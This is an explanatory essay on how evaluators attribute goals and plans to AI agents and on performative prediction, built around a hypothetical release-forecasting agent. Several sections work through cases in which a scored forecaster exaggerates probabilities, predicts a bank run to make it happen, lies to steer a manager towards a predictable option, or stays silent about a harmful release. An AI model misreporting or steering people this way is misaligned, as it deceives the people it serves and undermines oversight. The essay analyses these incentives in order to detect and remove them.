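# Attributing plans and goals to AI agents that can act on their own predictions

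## What does it mean to attribute a goal or a plan to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually one that runs on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as code editors and web browsers. People who test agents describe them as they would describe a person, saying that an agent thinks the test will fail, wants to finish the job or plans to rewrite the module. Each of these descriptions is an attribution, an evaluator's claim that the agent has a certain belief, goal or plan. Evaluators cannot observe a goal directly, so they infer it from what the agent does, what it writes about itself and the computations inside it.

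Attributing goals and plans correctly matters for safety because the same outcome can play very different roles in a system. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a system that may believe a war has broken out or may have the war as its goal. Telling these apart is harder when the agent can influence the outcome it predicts. The same sentence may then express an accurate forecast, a wish or a plan.

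### Belief, goal, intention and plan

A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a target state or ranks several such states. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes these definitions from a long tradition in philosophy and computer science. Beliefs come in degrees, which philosophers call credences. For example, someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain.

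A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about and would pursue by other means if circumstances changed. It is more than a desire, since people desire many things without acting to get them. An intention is a commitment to do something. A plan is a set of intended steps towards a goal, and it guides the agent's later choices.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example of predicting an action from a belief and a desire. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows both facts will predict that he stays away. The prediction depends on both, because someone who hoped to meet Sally could hold the same belief and go, and Jay could go despite wanting to avoid her if he hadn't heard she would be there.

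If Jay's goal is to avoid Sally, and she goes to the cinema instead of the party, he will stay away from the cinema and may go to the party after all. If by noon he has formed the intention to stay at home, he stops considering whether to go to the party and can safely invite a friend to dinner. If he has a plan to buy food and host the friend at eight, and the shop is closed, he will go to another shop without reconsidering the party.

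Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects some philosophers' attempts to reduce intentions to combinations of desire and belief. People often settle on a plan in advance, sometimes choosing among options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. We can then predict which option they will take from their plan, but not from their desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention also distinguishes intending to do something in the future from doing something intentionally. An agent that fixes a bug intentionally need not have planned anything beyond the fix.

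### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

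A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and expects it to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Under Dennett's working rules, the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards. The predictor credits the system with the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, and needs a special explanation before attributing a false belief or a self-destructive desire to it. This method is useful against a chess program because a typical position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen make sense for a player who wants to win.

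Dennett's intentional stance can be applied to anything, an objection he raises himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The stance then correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to fit. An evaluator can make the same mistake by watching an AI agent fail a test and then attributing to it a wish to fail. The attribution is useful only if it predicts something the evaluator did not already know.

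### What makes an attribution true?

Suppose the stance does work on some agent. Does the agent then have the goal, or is it merely handy to talk that way?

Interpretationists hold that attributing a goal or plan to a system is correct if it predicts the system's behaviour well. For Dennett, a system believes something if that belief belongs to the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour. This view need not imply that every thermometer has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which it is enough that someone could interpret the system as a believer, from a supplemented version with further conditions. Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would.

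Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. On this view, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition depends on the other, so a single act never determines a belief or a desire on its own. For example, someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

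Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske say that having a goal requires an internal state that represents the outcome and plays the right causal role in producing behaviour. Dennett treats the existence of such a state as a separate empirical claim. He holds that behaviour contains a real pattern, which one can accept while doubting that a matching pattern in the brain produces it.

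List takes a position between the camps. He keeps the intentional stance but treats its success as an indicator of agency, much as a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. By his test, a mental state causes an action if the agent would not have acted without that state and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances.

List's version seems the most useful for an evaluator. It treats a goal that predicts an agent's behavior well as a well-supported hypothesis, which examining the system's internals may still overturn. Dennett's view leaves less room for such a correction. If two sets of beliefs and goals predict an agent's behavior about equally well, and no further rule picks between them, he accepts that there may be no fact about which set the agent really has.

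### An agent that forecasts a release

Suppose an agent works for a software team. Every Monday morning it reads the list of open bugs and the latest test results, then posts the probability that the next release will ship by Friday. The team reads the forecast. The agent can also write fixes to the code and submit them.

Unlike a weather forecaster, this forecaster has two influence paths, which are routes by which an agent can change what it predicts. The first is through the team's response to the forecast. If the forecast is 40 per cent, the team's lead may call in another tester or give up on Friday, and if it is 80 per cent, people may decide that a late evening is worth it. The second is through the fixes, which improve the release whether or not anybody reads the forecast.

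This Monday the agent posts an 80 per cent chance that the release will ship. Perhaps this is only a prediction, which the agent reached by comparing the open bugs with those of earlier weeks. In that case, it would have posted 30 per cent just as readily if the comparison had supported that figure.

Perhaps the agent wants the release to ship. An agent can favour an outcome and still forecast it honestly, but this one might have raised an honest 70 to 80 because confident teams ship more often.

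Or perhaps the agent plans to make the release ship. It has decided to fix the login bug on Tuesday and the payment bug on Wednesday, and it estimates an 80 per cent chance of shipping given that it does both.

The forecast is the same number whether the evaluator says the agent predicts an outcome, has it as a goal, or plans to bring it about. These descriptions are compatible, since an agent with such a plan also has the goal and makes the prediction. The evaluator has to decide whether to attribute a goal or a plan as well as a prediction, and the forecast alone gives no reason to attribute either.

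### Behaviour, statements and internal computations

The intentional stance was designed to work from behavioural evidence. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbance. A pocket calculator fails this test because it doesn't persistently seek any state. One Monday forecast is a single act in a single situation, so it provides little evidence of whether an agent is goal-directed. Several months of forecasts and fixes would provide more, especially if they included weeks when things went wrong, though turning such a record into a formal measure of goal-directedness is a separate problem.

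Even a long record of behavior can make an agent seem to be pursuing a goal when it is acting out of habit. Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, in which a system represents the value of outcomes and works out which action leads to the best one, from habitual control, in which it has learned only which actions tend to have good results in which situations. An agent that files fixes out of habit behaves the same way as one that files them so that the release will ship, until the fixes stop helping the release.

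Language models add a difficulty because a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change their behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. In response, they suggest that each session may be a separate agent with its own goals, or that a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied outputs. If each session is a separate agent, an evaluator can learn rather little about one session from earlier ones.

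An agent's statement of its goal may be more precise than the goal itself. With people, such statements are often a quick way to learn what they want. Dennett calls a person's unforced word the very best evidence of a desire, and asks how else anyone could discover that somebody wants a two-egg mushroom omelet. But he also warns that putting a desire into words can make it more precise than it was. A customer who orders baked beans has no answer ready when the waiter asks how many. Similarly, an agent that has to fill in a box marked "goal" will write something there, even if it had no goal that specific beforehand.

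Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words, before they answer. Chalmers warns that these texts often misstate why the model answered as it did and probably leave a lot out. The experiments he cites, by Turpin and colleagues, are from 2023, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in today's systems. A plan that an agent writes down in advance is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because an evaluator can check whether the agent follows the plan. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that coding agents often write a plan and then follow it. The Monday forecast is an awkward case because it is both a statement about the release and an act that may influence the team.

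That leaves the internal computations, which evaluators can access far better in an AI system than in a brain. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Li's team could also alter the activity so that it encoded a white tile where a black one lay, and the network's moves changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence of something like a belief about the board, because the network's internal state carries information about the board and its behaviour depends on that information.

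Goals are harder to probe for, because training a probe requires known right answers and nobody has an independent list of a system's goals. Chalmers saw no obvious way around this in early 2025. Suppose a probe finds that the release agent represents the proposition "the release ships on Friday". The agent might expect this, aim at it, or only be supposing it to work out what would follow. An evaluator would like to have what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running list that labels each proposition as a goal or as a judgement with its credence. He describes this as a long-term project.

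### When the three descriptions come apart

Without such a log, the practical approach is to observe what the agent does when circumstances change. Other things being equal, the three descriptions of the Monday forecast then predict different behavior.

| What changes | It only predicts that the release will ship | It wants the release to ship | It plans to make the release ship |
|---|---|---|---|
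| The manager cancels the release | The forecast falls to near zero, and nothing else changes | The forecast falls, and the agent looks for ways to revive the release | The agent drops or reworks the remaining steps together |
| Nobody reads the forecast, and the agent knows it | The agent goes on posting its forecast | The agent looks for another way to help the release along | The agent replaces the forecast if posting it was one of the steps, and otherwise carries on with its fixes |
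| Shipping becomes harmful | The forecast changes only if the agent expects the team to stop | The agent presses on, unless avoiding the harm matters more to it | The agent continues with its steps until something makes it reconsider |

An agent that stops working on a release when the team cancels it may still have been planning to get it out. Agents of this kind mostly get their goals from a user's instructions, so the agent may have stopped because its goal was to do what the team wanted. Continuing after the cancellation is stronger evidence of a plan, because an agent that keeps filing fixes for the cancelled release and argues for bringing it back is hard to describe as only a forecaster.

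The test is cleaner when no one reads the forecast, because the agent can then influence the outcome only through its other actions. An agent that only predicts has no reason to change its behavior when its forecast goes unread. If it starts to message the lead directly, or files twice as many fixes as usual, the evaluator has some reason to think that the forecast was a means to an end.

A wrong attribution does the most harm when the release itself is harmful. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent finds that the new version deletes some customers' files, and the team has not noticed. An agent that only predicts might keep its forecast at 80 per cent and not mention the problem, because predicting gives it no reason to warn anyone. An agent with shipping as its goal might also stay silent, because a warning would stop the release. The team would see the same behaviour in both cases, but the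 remedies differ. An instruction to report hazards may be enough for the agent that only predicts. With the other agent, the team would also have to question the purpose of its fixes and stop treating its Monday forecast as a neutral estimate.

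## What does a forecast reveal when the forecaster can affect the outcome?

Suppose the release agent stops filing fixes for a few months, so it can affect the release only through the people who read its Monday forecast. That forecast is a performative prediction, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives forecasts of inflation, crime and mortality as examples. People who expect prices to rise, for instance, may buy sooner and push prices up.

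### From the announced probability to the real one

The agent announces a probability p that the release will ship, and f(p) is the probability that it ships once the team has read p. If the team ignores the forecast, f(p) is the same for every p. If a high forecast encourages the team, f(p) rises with p, and if it makes them complacent, f(p) falls.

A fixed point is a forecast p that is still correct after the team has reacted to it, so f(p) = p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on them when deciding what to do. If f has no jumps, at least one fixed point always exists. In economics, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when the public reacts to it.

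If the chance of success jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that is still correct once posted. Suppose the team's lead calls in extra testers whenever the agent puts the chance of an on-time release below 50 per cent, which guarantees the release, and otherwise does nothing, in which case the release slips. Any forecast below 50 per cent then makes the true chance 100 per cent, and any other forecast makes it zero, so the agent has no correct number to post. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for a forecaster of Covid-19 cases whose warnings lead to social distancing.

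There can also be several fixed points. Suppose the team reacts like this:

f(p) = p − 2(p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. At any other forecast, the release's actual chance is higher or lower than the one announced. For example, announcing 80 per cent gives the release an 84 per cent chance, and announcing 30 per cent gives it a 25 per cent chance.

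Suppose the agent now posts, each Monday, the probability that the previous Monday's forecast brought about. If it starts at 0.6, its next forecasts are about 0.63, 0.67, 0.71 and 0.76, and they keep rising towards 0.9. If it starts at 0.4, they fall towards 0.1. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby forecasts because the slope of f is 0.36 at both, so a small gap between a forecast and the fixed point shrinks to about a third of its size each week. At 0.5 the slope is 1.32, so the gap grows by about a third each week and the fixed point repels nearby forecasts.

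The agent followed the same rule in both records, and that rule favours neither outcome. The records differ only because the agent's first forecast differed. But an evaluator who saw only the first record might well suspect the agent of using its forecasts to get the release shipped, because the forecasts rise for weeks and the team's success rate rises with them.

### What the Brier loss rewards

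Developers usually train or pay a forecaster using a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast according to what then happens. The quadratic, or Brier, loss counts a shipped release as 1 and a missed one as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. John McCarthy stated that condition in 1956. Similarly, people who infer someone's beliefs from bets must assume that the bettor cannot influence the event.

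To see what goes wrong without it, suppose the real probability of shipping is q. The expected loss is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it is largest when q is one half. A forecaster without influence cannot change this uncertainty, so it sets p equal to q. The release agent's forecast affects the outcome, so q is now f(p), and the agent can lower its loss by making the outcome more certain.

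| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Penalty for misreporting | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.002 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.09 |

Among the honest reports, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the lowest loss, and 0.5 does far worse. But the lowest loss overall comes from reporting about 0.953 or 0.047. If the agent announces 0.953, the real probability rises to about 0.912. The added certainty about the outcome reduces the loss by more than overstating the chance by four points increases it. Even if the agent claimed to be certain that the release will ship, it would score no worse than with an honest 0.9.

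An agent that cares only about its score will exaggerate its forecast, which makes the release more likely. It looks just like an agent that wants to ship, but it doesn't care whether the release happens, because announcing 0.047 and making the release less likely would have earned exactly the same score.

What if the agent picks 0.953 every week? It may prefer shipping, or it may break ties by naming the higher number, or its training may have happened to start on that side. One test is to turn the question round and ask for the probability that the release will slip. An agent that favours high numbers will now answer 0.953 and push the team towards failure, while one that favours shipping will answer 0.047. A stronger test is to change the scoring so that sinking the release pays slightly better. If the agent gives up some of its score to keep the release on course, a preference about the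 release is a good explanation. (FixDT, a proposed decision theory, builds on this kind of choice by letting an agent select among fixed points according to what it wants.)

Exact ties like this one depend on a symmetrical f. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in a town where readers withdraw their money if they expect one. Their formula is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and the honest reports 0.1 and 0.9 again tie at a Brier loss of 0.09. The tie disappears once the forecaster can misreport. The best report on the low side is about 0.03, with a loss of 0.078, but announcing a run as certain makes it 94.6 per cent likely and gives a loss of only 0.054. A forecaster that minimises its expected Brier loss would therefore help to ruin the bank every time. The shape of the readers' reaction fully explains this choice,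 so the choice doesn't show that the forecaster wants bank runs.

### How far a scored forecast can stray

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, a little calculus gives the size of the exaggeration. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of f, or how strongly the real probability responds to a small change in the forecast. At 0.953 the slope is 0.09 and the distance from one half is 0.453, which gives the misreport of 0.041. An honest report can be the best one only if it is exactly 50 per cent or if the team doesn't respond to small changes around it. Those are rare coincidences. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, and for a broad class of randomly drawn reactions, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

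They also show that the misreport can be no larger than the strength of the forecaster's influence, multiplied by how steeply the rule rewards certainty and divided by how sharply it punishes small errors. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, this limit is half the strength of the influence. If ten extra points in the forecast never move the real probability by more than two, the misreport is at most ten points, and the best report lies within 12.5 points of the only fixed point. The guarantee about the fixed point requires the real probability to move by less than the forecast does. The release team fails that condition around 0.5, where the slope is 1.32.

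For yes-or-no questions, a better scoring rule could shrink the error further. A designer who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with rules that grow exponentially, and they show that any rule that achieves it must make the forecaster care enormously more about accuracy at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a small error near two thirds but only a few cents for the same error near one half, and a model trained this way might forecast badly near one half. If several fixed points exist, and so several honest answers, such a rule will favour either the highest or the lowest.

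Even this solution fails when there are three possible outcomes. If the release can ship, slip by a week or be cancelled, the forecaster can change its report in ways that barely alter the reward for certainty, while the team's reaction makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues use such cases to prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, however weak the forecaster's influence. The smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

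Their simulations show how large the misreports can be. With two outcomes and a linear reaction, the worst misreports reach the theoretical bound for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes, the researchers drew 1,000 reactions at random and solved 948 of them within the time limit. On average, the best report was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. (These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so they are not quite percentage points.) The simulations use toy worlds with linear reactions, so the results are not estimates for real teams or markets, but they do suggest that the problem is more than a mathematical curiosity.

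### Maximising the score or matching the outcome

So far the forecaster has accounted for its own influence when choosing its report, but many forecasters don't. A performatively optimal report earns the best expected score once that influence is counted, like 0.953 above. A performatively stable report is one the forecaster would not want to revise, given the probabilities it produced. The report of 0.953 was not stable, because it produced a probability of 0.912, and given that probability, a report of 0.912 would have scored better. A report of 0.9 is stable. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, including 0.5, even though it repels nearby forecasts.

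The kind of report an agent gives depends largely on its training. In ordinary supervised training, the developers compare a forecast with what happened and adjust the model towards the outcome, which they treat as unaffected by the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions such training converges to a fixed point, and that the starting position determines which one. Reinforcement learning that tries different forecasts and strengthens those that score well leads instead to performatively optimal reports. So does a search over many training set-ups that keeps the one with the best total score.

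Steering can also appear without anyone training for it. Hudson points out that a model may have learned to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or that a model trained on historical data, which it could not influence, may behave differently once it knows that people are reading its forecasts. Many current language models first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards their outputs for the effect on the people who rate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as pressure towards steering.

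An evaluator who catches the release agent exaggerating should therefore first find out how its developers trained it. If they rewarded it for its score on live forecasts, one would expect it to exaggerate even if it had no interest in releases. If they trained it only to match past outcomes, a persistent four-point exaggeration needs another explanation, such as a learned search for good scores, miscalibration or a preference for shipping.

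### Rules that remove the incentive to steer

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes fining forecasters for misreporting. In one of its models, the real probability moves a fraction of the way towards the expert's announcement. Suppose that fraction is 0.3 and the release has an 80 per cent chance before the announcement. Without a fine, the expert minimises the expected Brier loss by announcing 100 per cent. If an auditor imposes an average fine of half the square of the misreport, the best announcement falls to 90 per cent, and a fine ten times larger lowers it to about 82. No fine of this form, however large, brings it all the way to 80, because close to the honest answer the fine for a small misreport is negligible while the gain from shifting the probability is not.

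Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The expert gets a fixed salary and is fined only for misreporting, so honesty is the expert's best option. But the auditor has to know the true probability well enough to recognise a misreport, and an auditor who knows that hardly needs the expert. Chan also says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

His rule counts a forecast as honest if it gives the probability that held before the announcement. In the drift model that probability is a fixed point, meaning that announcing it doesn't change it. In his other model, where confident forecasts provoke a reaction, it usually isn't. An expert in that model who announces a prior chance of 90 per cent lowers the real chance to about 64 per cent, and would be paid for a forecast that became false when people read it.

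More recent proposals change the question the forecaster answers. In a conditional forecast, the release agent gives one probability if the lead adds a tester and another if she doesn't. If the forecast affects the release only through her decision, neither probability depends on what the agent says. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct answer always exists in that case.

The agent still has an incentive to steer, though, because it can influence the decision. Suppose, in an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, that the release has a 50 per cent chance with the extra tester and 25 per cent without, and that the lead chooses whichever option has the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, the lead adds the tester and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it falsely forecasts 20 per cent with the tester, she leaves the team as it is, the agent's 25 per cent forecast is correct,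 and its expected loss is about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the tester option is never tried. The agent appears to be sabotaging the release, but it is only steering the lead towards the option whose outcome is easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster for how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, and adds an accuracy bonus too small to change the decision. It assumes that we can specify what the decision-maker wants, that she always takes the option the forecast favours, and that we know a minimum gap in value between any two options. It also gives the forecaster a reason to want the release to ship, which is a problem for an evaluator who wanted a neutral forecaster.

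The other remedy subtracts an estimate of the uncertainty from the loss, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. In the worked example, this leaves only (p − f(p))², which is zero at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The agent no longer has an incentive to exaggerate, and it has three equally good answers instead of two. Estimating the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast and decision. These are easy enough to get with thousands of similar cases but harder with one release a week, when no two weeks are quite the same.

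Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Making the outcome easier to predict raises all the accuracy scores equally and leaves the differences unchanged, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum rules let a decision-maker reliably find and take her best option. The proof assumes that the forecasts are conditional and that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

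In a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models that Hudson trained without this competition steered the user towards predictable actions. They forecast the chosen action well and the others badly, and the user ended up worse off. The zero-sum objective prevented this and could also train it out of models that had already learned it. If an agent keeps steering under such a rule, an evaluator has more reason to suspect that it cares about the outcome, because its score no longer explains the behaviour. But this result has only been shown in a toy environment.

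### Who chooses among several honest answers?

Removing the incentive to misreport doesn't determine which fixed point, or self-fulfilling prediction, the agent will announce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this as a difficulty for its own proposal, an AI that only answers questions. Even a system that only makes predictions may in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling one to give.

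One response is to ask the agent what would happen if nobody read its answer. The release agent would then report, say, the 60 per cent chance that the team has when left to itself. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that whoever asks the question will read the answer, and so knows that the number describes a situation they are not in. This objection seems right for someone deciding what to do, but an evaluator can still use the unread forecast as a baseline for measuring the agent's influence.

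Heitzig would rather remove the system's choice of forecast than its influence on the outcome. He imagines a founder who asks about her startup's chances when a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if announced. By picking one of these numbers, the system would make a decision about her future that her question gave it no grounds to make. He therefore has it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. In the simplest version, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is the interval from the baseline, which is the probability if nobody reads the forecast, to the fixed point reached by repeatedly updating the forecast. For the release team with a baseline of 60 per cent, the interval would run from 60 to 90 per cent.

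The vague answer is still informative because it shows how much depends on the team's reaction. The construction assumes that the system can estimate how people would respond to every answer it might give, including ranges. It also assumes that the system follows the rule, which scoring rules can do little to ensure because, as Heitzig notes, they do not reliably elicit honest sets. An interval that starts from the baseline can also miss self-fulfilling answers on the other side of it. The release team's interval leaves out 10 per cent, for example, and a variant that Heitzig designed to include every self-fulfilling answer would have to stretch at least from 10 to 90 per cent.

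Bengio and colleagues want a "disinterested" predictor, one whose training depends only on a fixed body of data and prior assumptions, so that the consequences of its published answers never feed back into training. It may predict that a confident forecast would help the release, but its training has never rewarded it for helping. Their safety proof shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that such predictors are rare among possible predictors and that training does not favour them by accident. Both are assumptions about systems that nobody has yet built to this design. The paper sets out requirements for preparing the data but does not supply a finished method.

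A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still face several possible forecasts, each of which would come true if made. According to Heitzig, this research programme currently leaves the choice among them to human judgement that others can audit, and he offers his rule as a replacement. In either case, an evaluator who sees a forecast of 90 per cent where 10 per cent would have been equally correct should look for an explanation in the people or the rule that made the choice before attributing a preference to the agent.

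## Is a prediction of one's own action a belief or a decision?

Suppose the release agent writes, next to its Monday forecast, "I will fix the login bug on Tuesday." It may have checked its record and predicted this because it nearly always fixes bugs of this kind. Or it may have decided to fix the bug because the bug is holding up the release. The agent would write the same sentence in both cases, but an evaluator has grounds to attribute a plan only if the agent has decided to fix the bug.

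### Two ways to know what you will do

A player can expect to lose tomorrow's match because she predicts that she will, or because she has decided to throw it. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) distinguishes the two by the question each answers, and credits Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Stuart Hampshire's *Freedom of the Individual* (1965) with helpful discussions of the distinction. The player who predicts asks whether she will lose, and answers from evidence such as her opponent's strength, as she could for any other player. The player who decides asks whether to lose, which nobody else can settle for her, and answers from whatever counts in favour of losing, such as saving her energy.

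Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, recall a related point of Anscombe's, which philosophers now call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world match it. If the login bug is still there at the end of Tuesday, an agent that only predicted the fix should correct its prediction, but an agent that intended the fix has a reason to work on it on Wednesday.

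### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

According to the philosopher David Velleman, to intend to do something is to believe that you will do it, where the belief helps to make itself true. The decision theorist James Joyce adopts much of this account, and Liu and Price quote his summary of it. Suppose you are sure that believing you will go to the party would make you go, and that believing you will stay at home would make you stay. You may then believe either one, whatever your other evidence, because whichever you believe will be correct. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. The two beliefs are fixed points, like the release team's forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent.

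But something has to make the belief come true. A person can be convinced on Sunday night that she will get up at six and still be in bed at eight. Her belief gets her up only if she is already disposed to do what she believes she will do, or has already committed herself to getting up. That disposition or commitment seems to explain the action that the theory says the belief explains. The same objection is stronger against theories that identify an action with a belief about it.

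Hieronymi tells a story that supports the objection. A student volunteers for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her prediction does not make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, the scientists still have to make her decide to go, and she will then decide because of a reason to walk, such as the fresh air, and not because the evidence shows that she will.

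Joyce's version partly answers the objection. He treats the belief as one part of an intention and adds a desire-like part. While someone deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on an act rises as the act comes to look better than the alternatives, and she has decided once she is certain. This account of deliberation is workable, but it concedes much of the objection, because the agent's preferences now determine which self-fulfilling belief it forms. An evaluator who learns only that the agent believes it will fix the bug still doesn't know why it believes that.

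### The crowding-out thesis

Can an agent assign a probability to taking an action while it is deciding whether to take it? Philosophers call this probability an act credence. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent has no use for act credences, and Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz, a critic of the thesis, gives its standard statement in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi takes the strong thesis to cover only the choice the agent is making now. If the release agent will decide on Tuesday whether to fix the bug, it may say on Monday that there is a 90 per cent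 chance that it will fix it, just as it might predict what a colleague will do.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz states it. An agent choosing between two fixes can be certain that it will choose one or the other, and this certainty does no harm. Levi also distinguishes a probability of one from absolute certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will approach one half with probability one, though it remains possible that it won't. His own weak thesis therefore requires only that each option remain a serious possibility for the agent. He largely keeps the strong thesis, but says that Rabinowicz misdescribes the case for it. Levi claims that an agent can have act credences without contradicting itself, but that they are useless for deliberation and that the agent should not also treat them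 as its betting rates.

The thesis matters to decision theory because Richard Jeffrey's system assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. Levi concludes that the system is unacceptable. Rabinowicz thinks it only needs repair, because it evaluates an act by the probabilities of its consequences if the agent performs it, and the agent can have those conditional probabilities without assigning a probability to the act itself.

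Still, act credences can slip back in. Suppose a monitoring tool predicts whether the release agent will file a fix. The agent thinks that it files a fix nine times in ten when the tool predicts one, and one time in ten when it doesn't. It also thinks that the tool predicts a fix before nine in ten of the occasions when the agent files one, and before one in ten of the others. If a is the probability that the agent files a fix and b the probability that the tool predicts one, then

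a = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)

b = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

The only solution is a = b = 0.5. The agent has said nothing directly about what it will do, but its opinions about the tool commit it to an act credence of exactly one half. Rabinowicz gives the general equations. Levi recognises the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice with great accuracy, and concludes that such puzzles are not proper decision problems.

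### Betting on your own action

The traditional way to measure a credence is to offer bets. Suppose someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet for 90 units, and the bet pays 200 units if it rains. Her betting rate is the price divided by the payout, or 0.45, and on the usual view that is her credence in rain.

This method fails when people bet on their own actions. Suppose fixing the login bug is worth 10 units more to the release agent than leaving it, and someone offers to sell the agent, for 0.95 units, a bet that pays 1 unit if it fixes the bug.

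| What the agent does | Value without the bet | Value with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 10 | 10.05 |
| Leaves the bug | 0 | −0.95 |

At any price below 1, the agent does best to buy the bet and fix the bug, so its betting rate is 1. This rate shows only that the agent prefers fixing the bug to leaving it, though on the usual view it would mean the agent is certain that it will fix the bug. The rate would still be 1 if fixing were better by only a hundredth of a unit.

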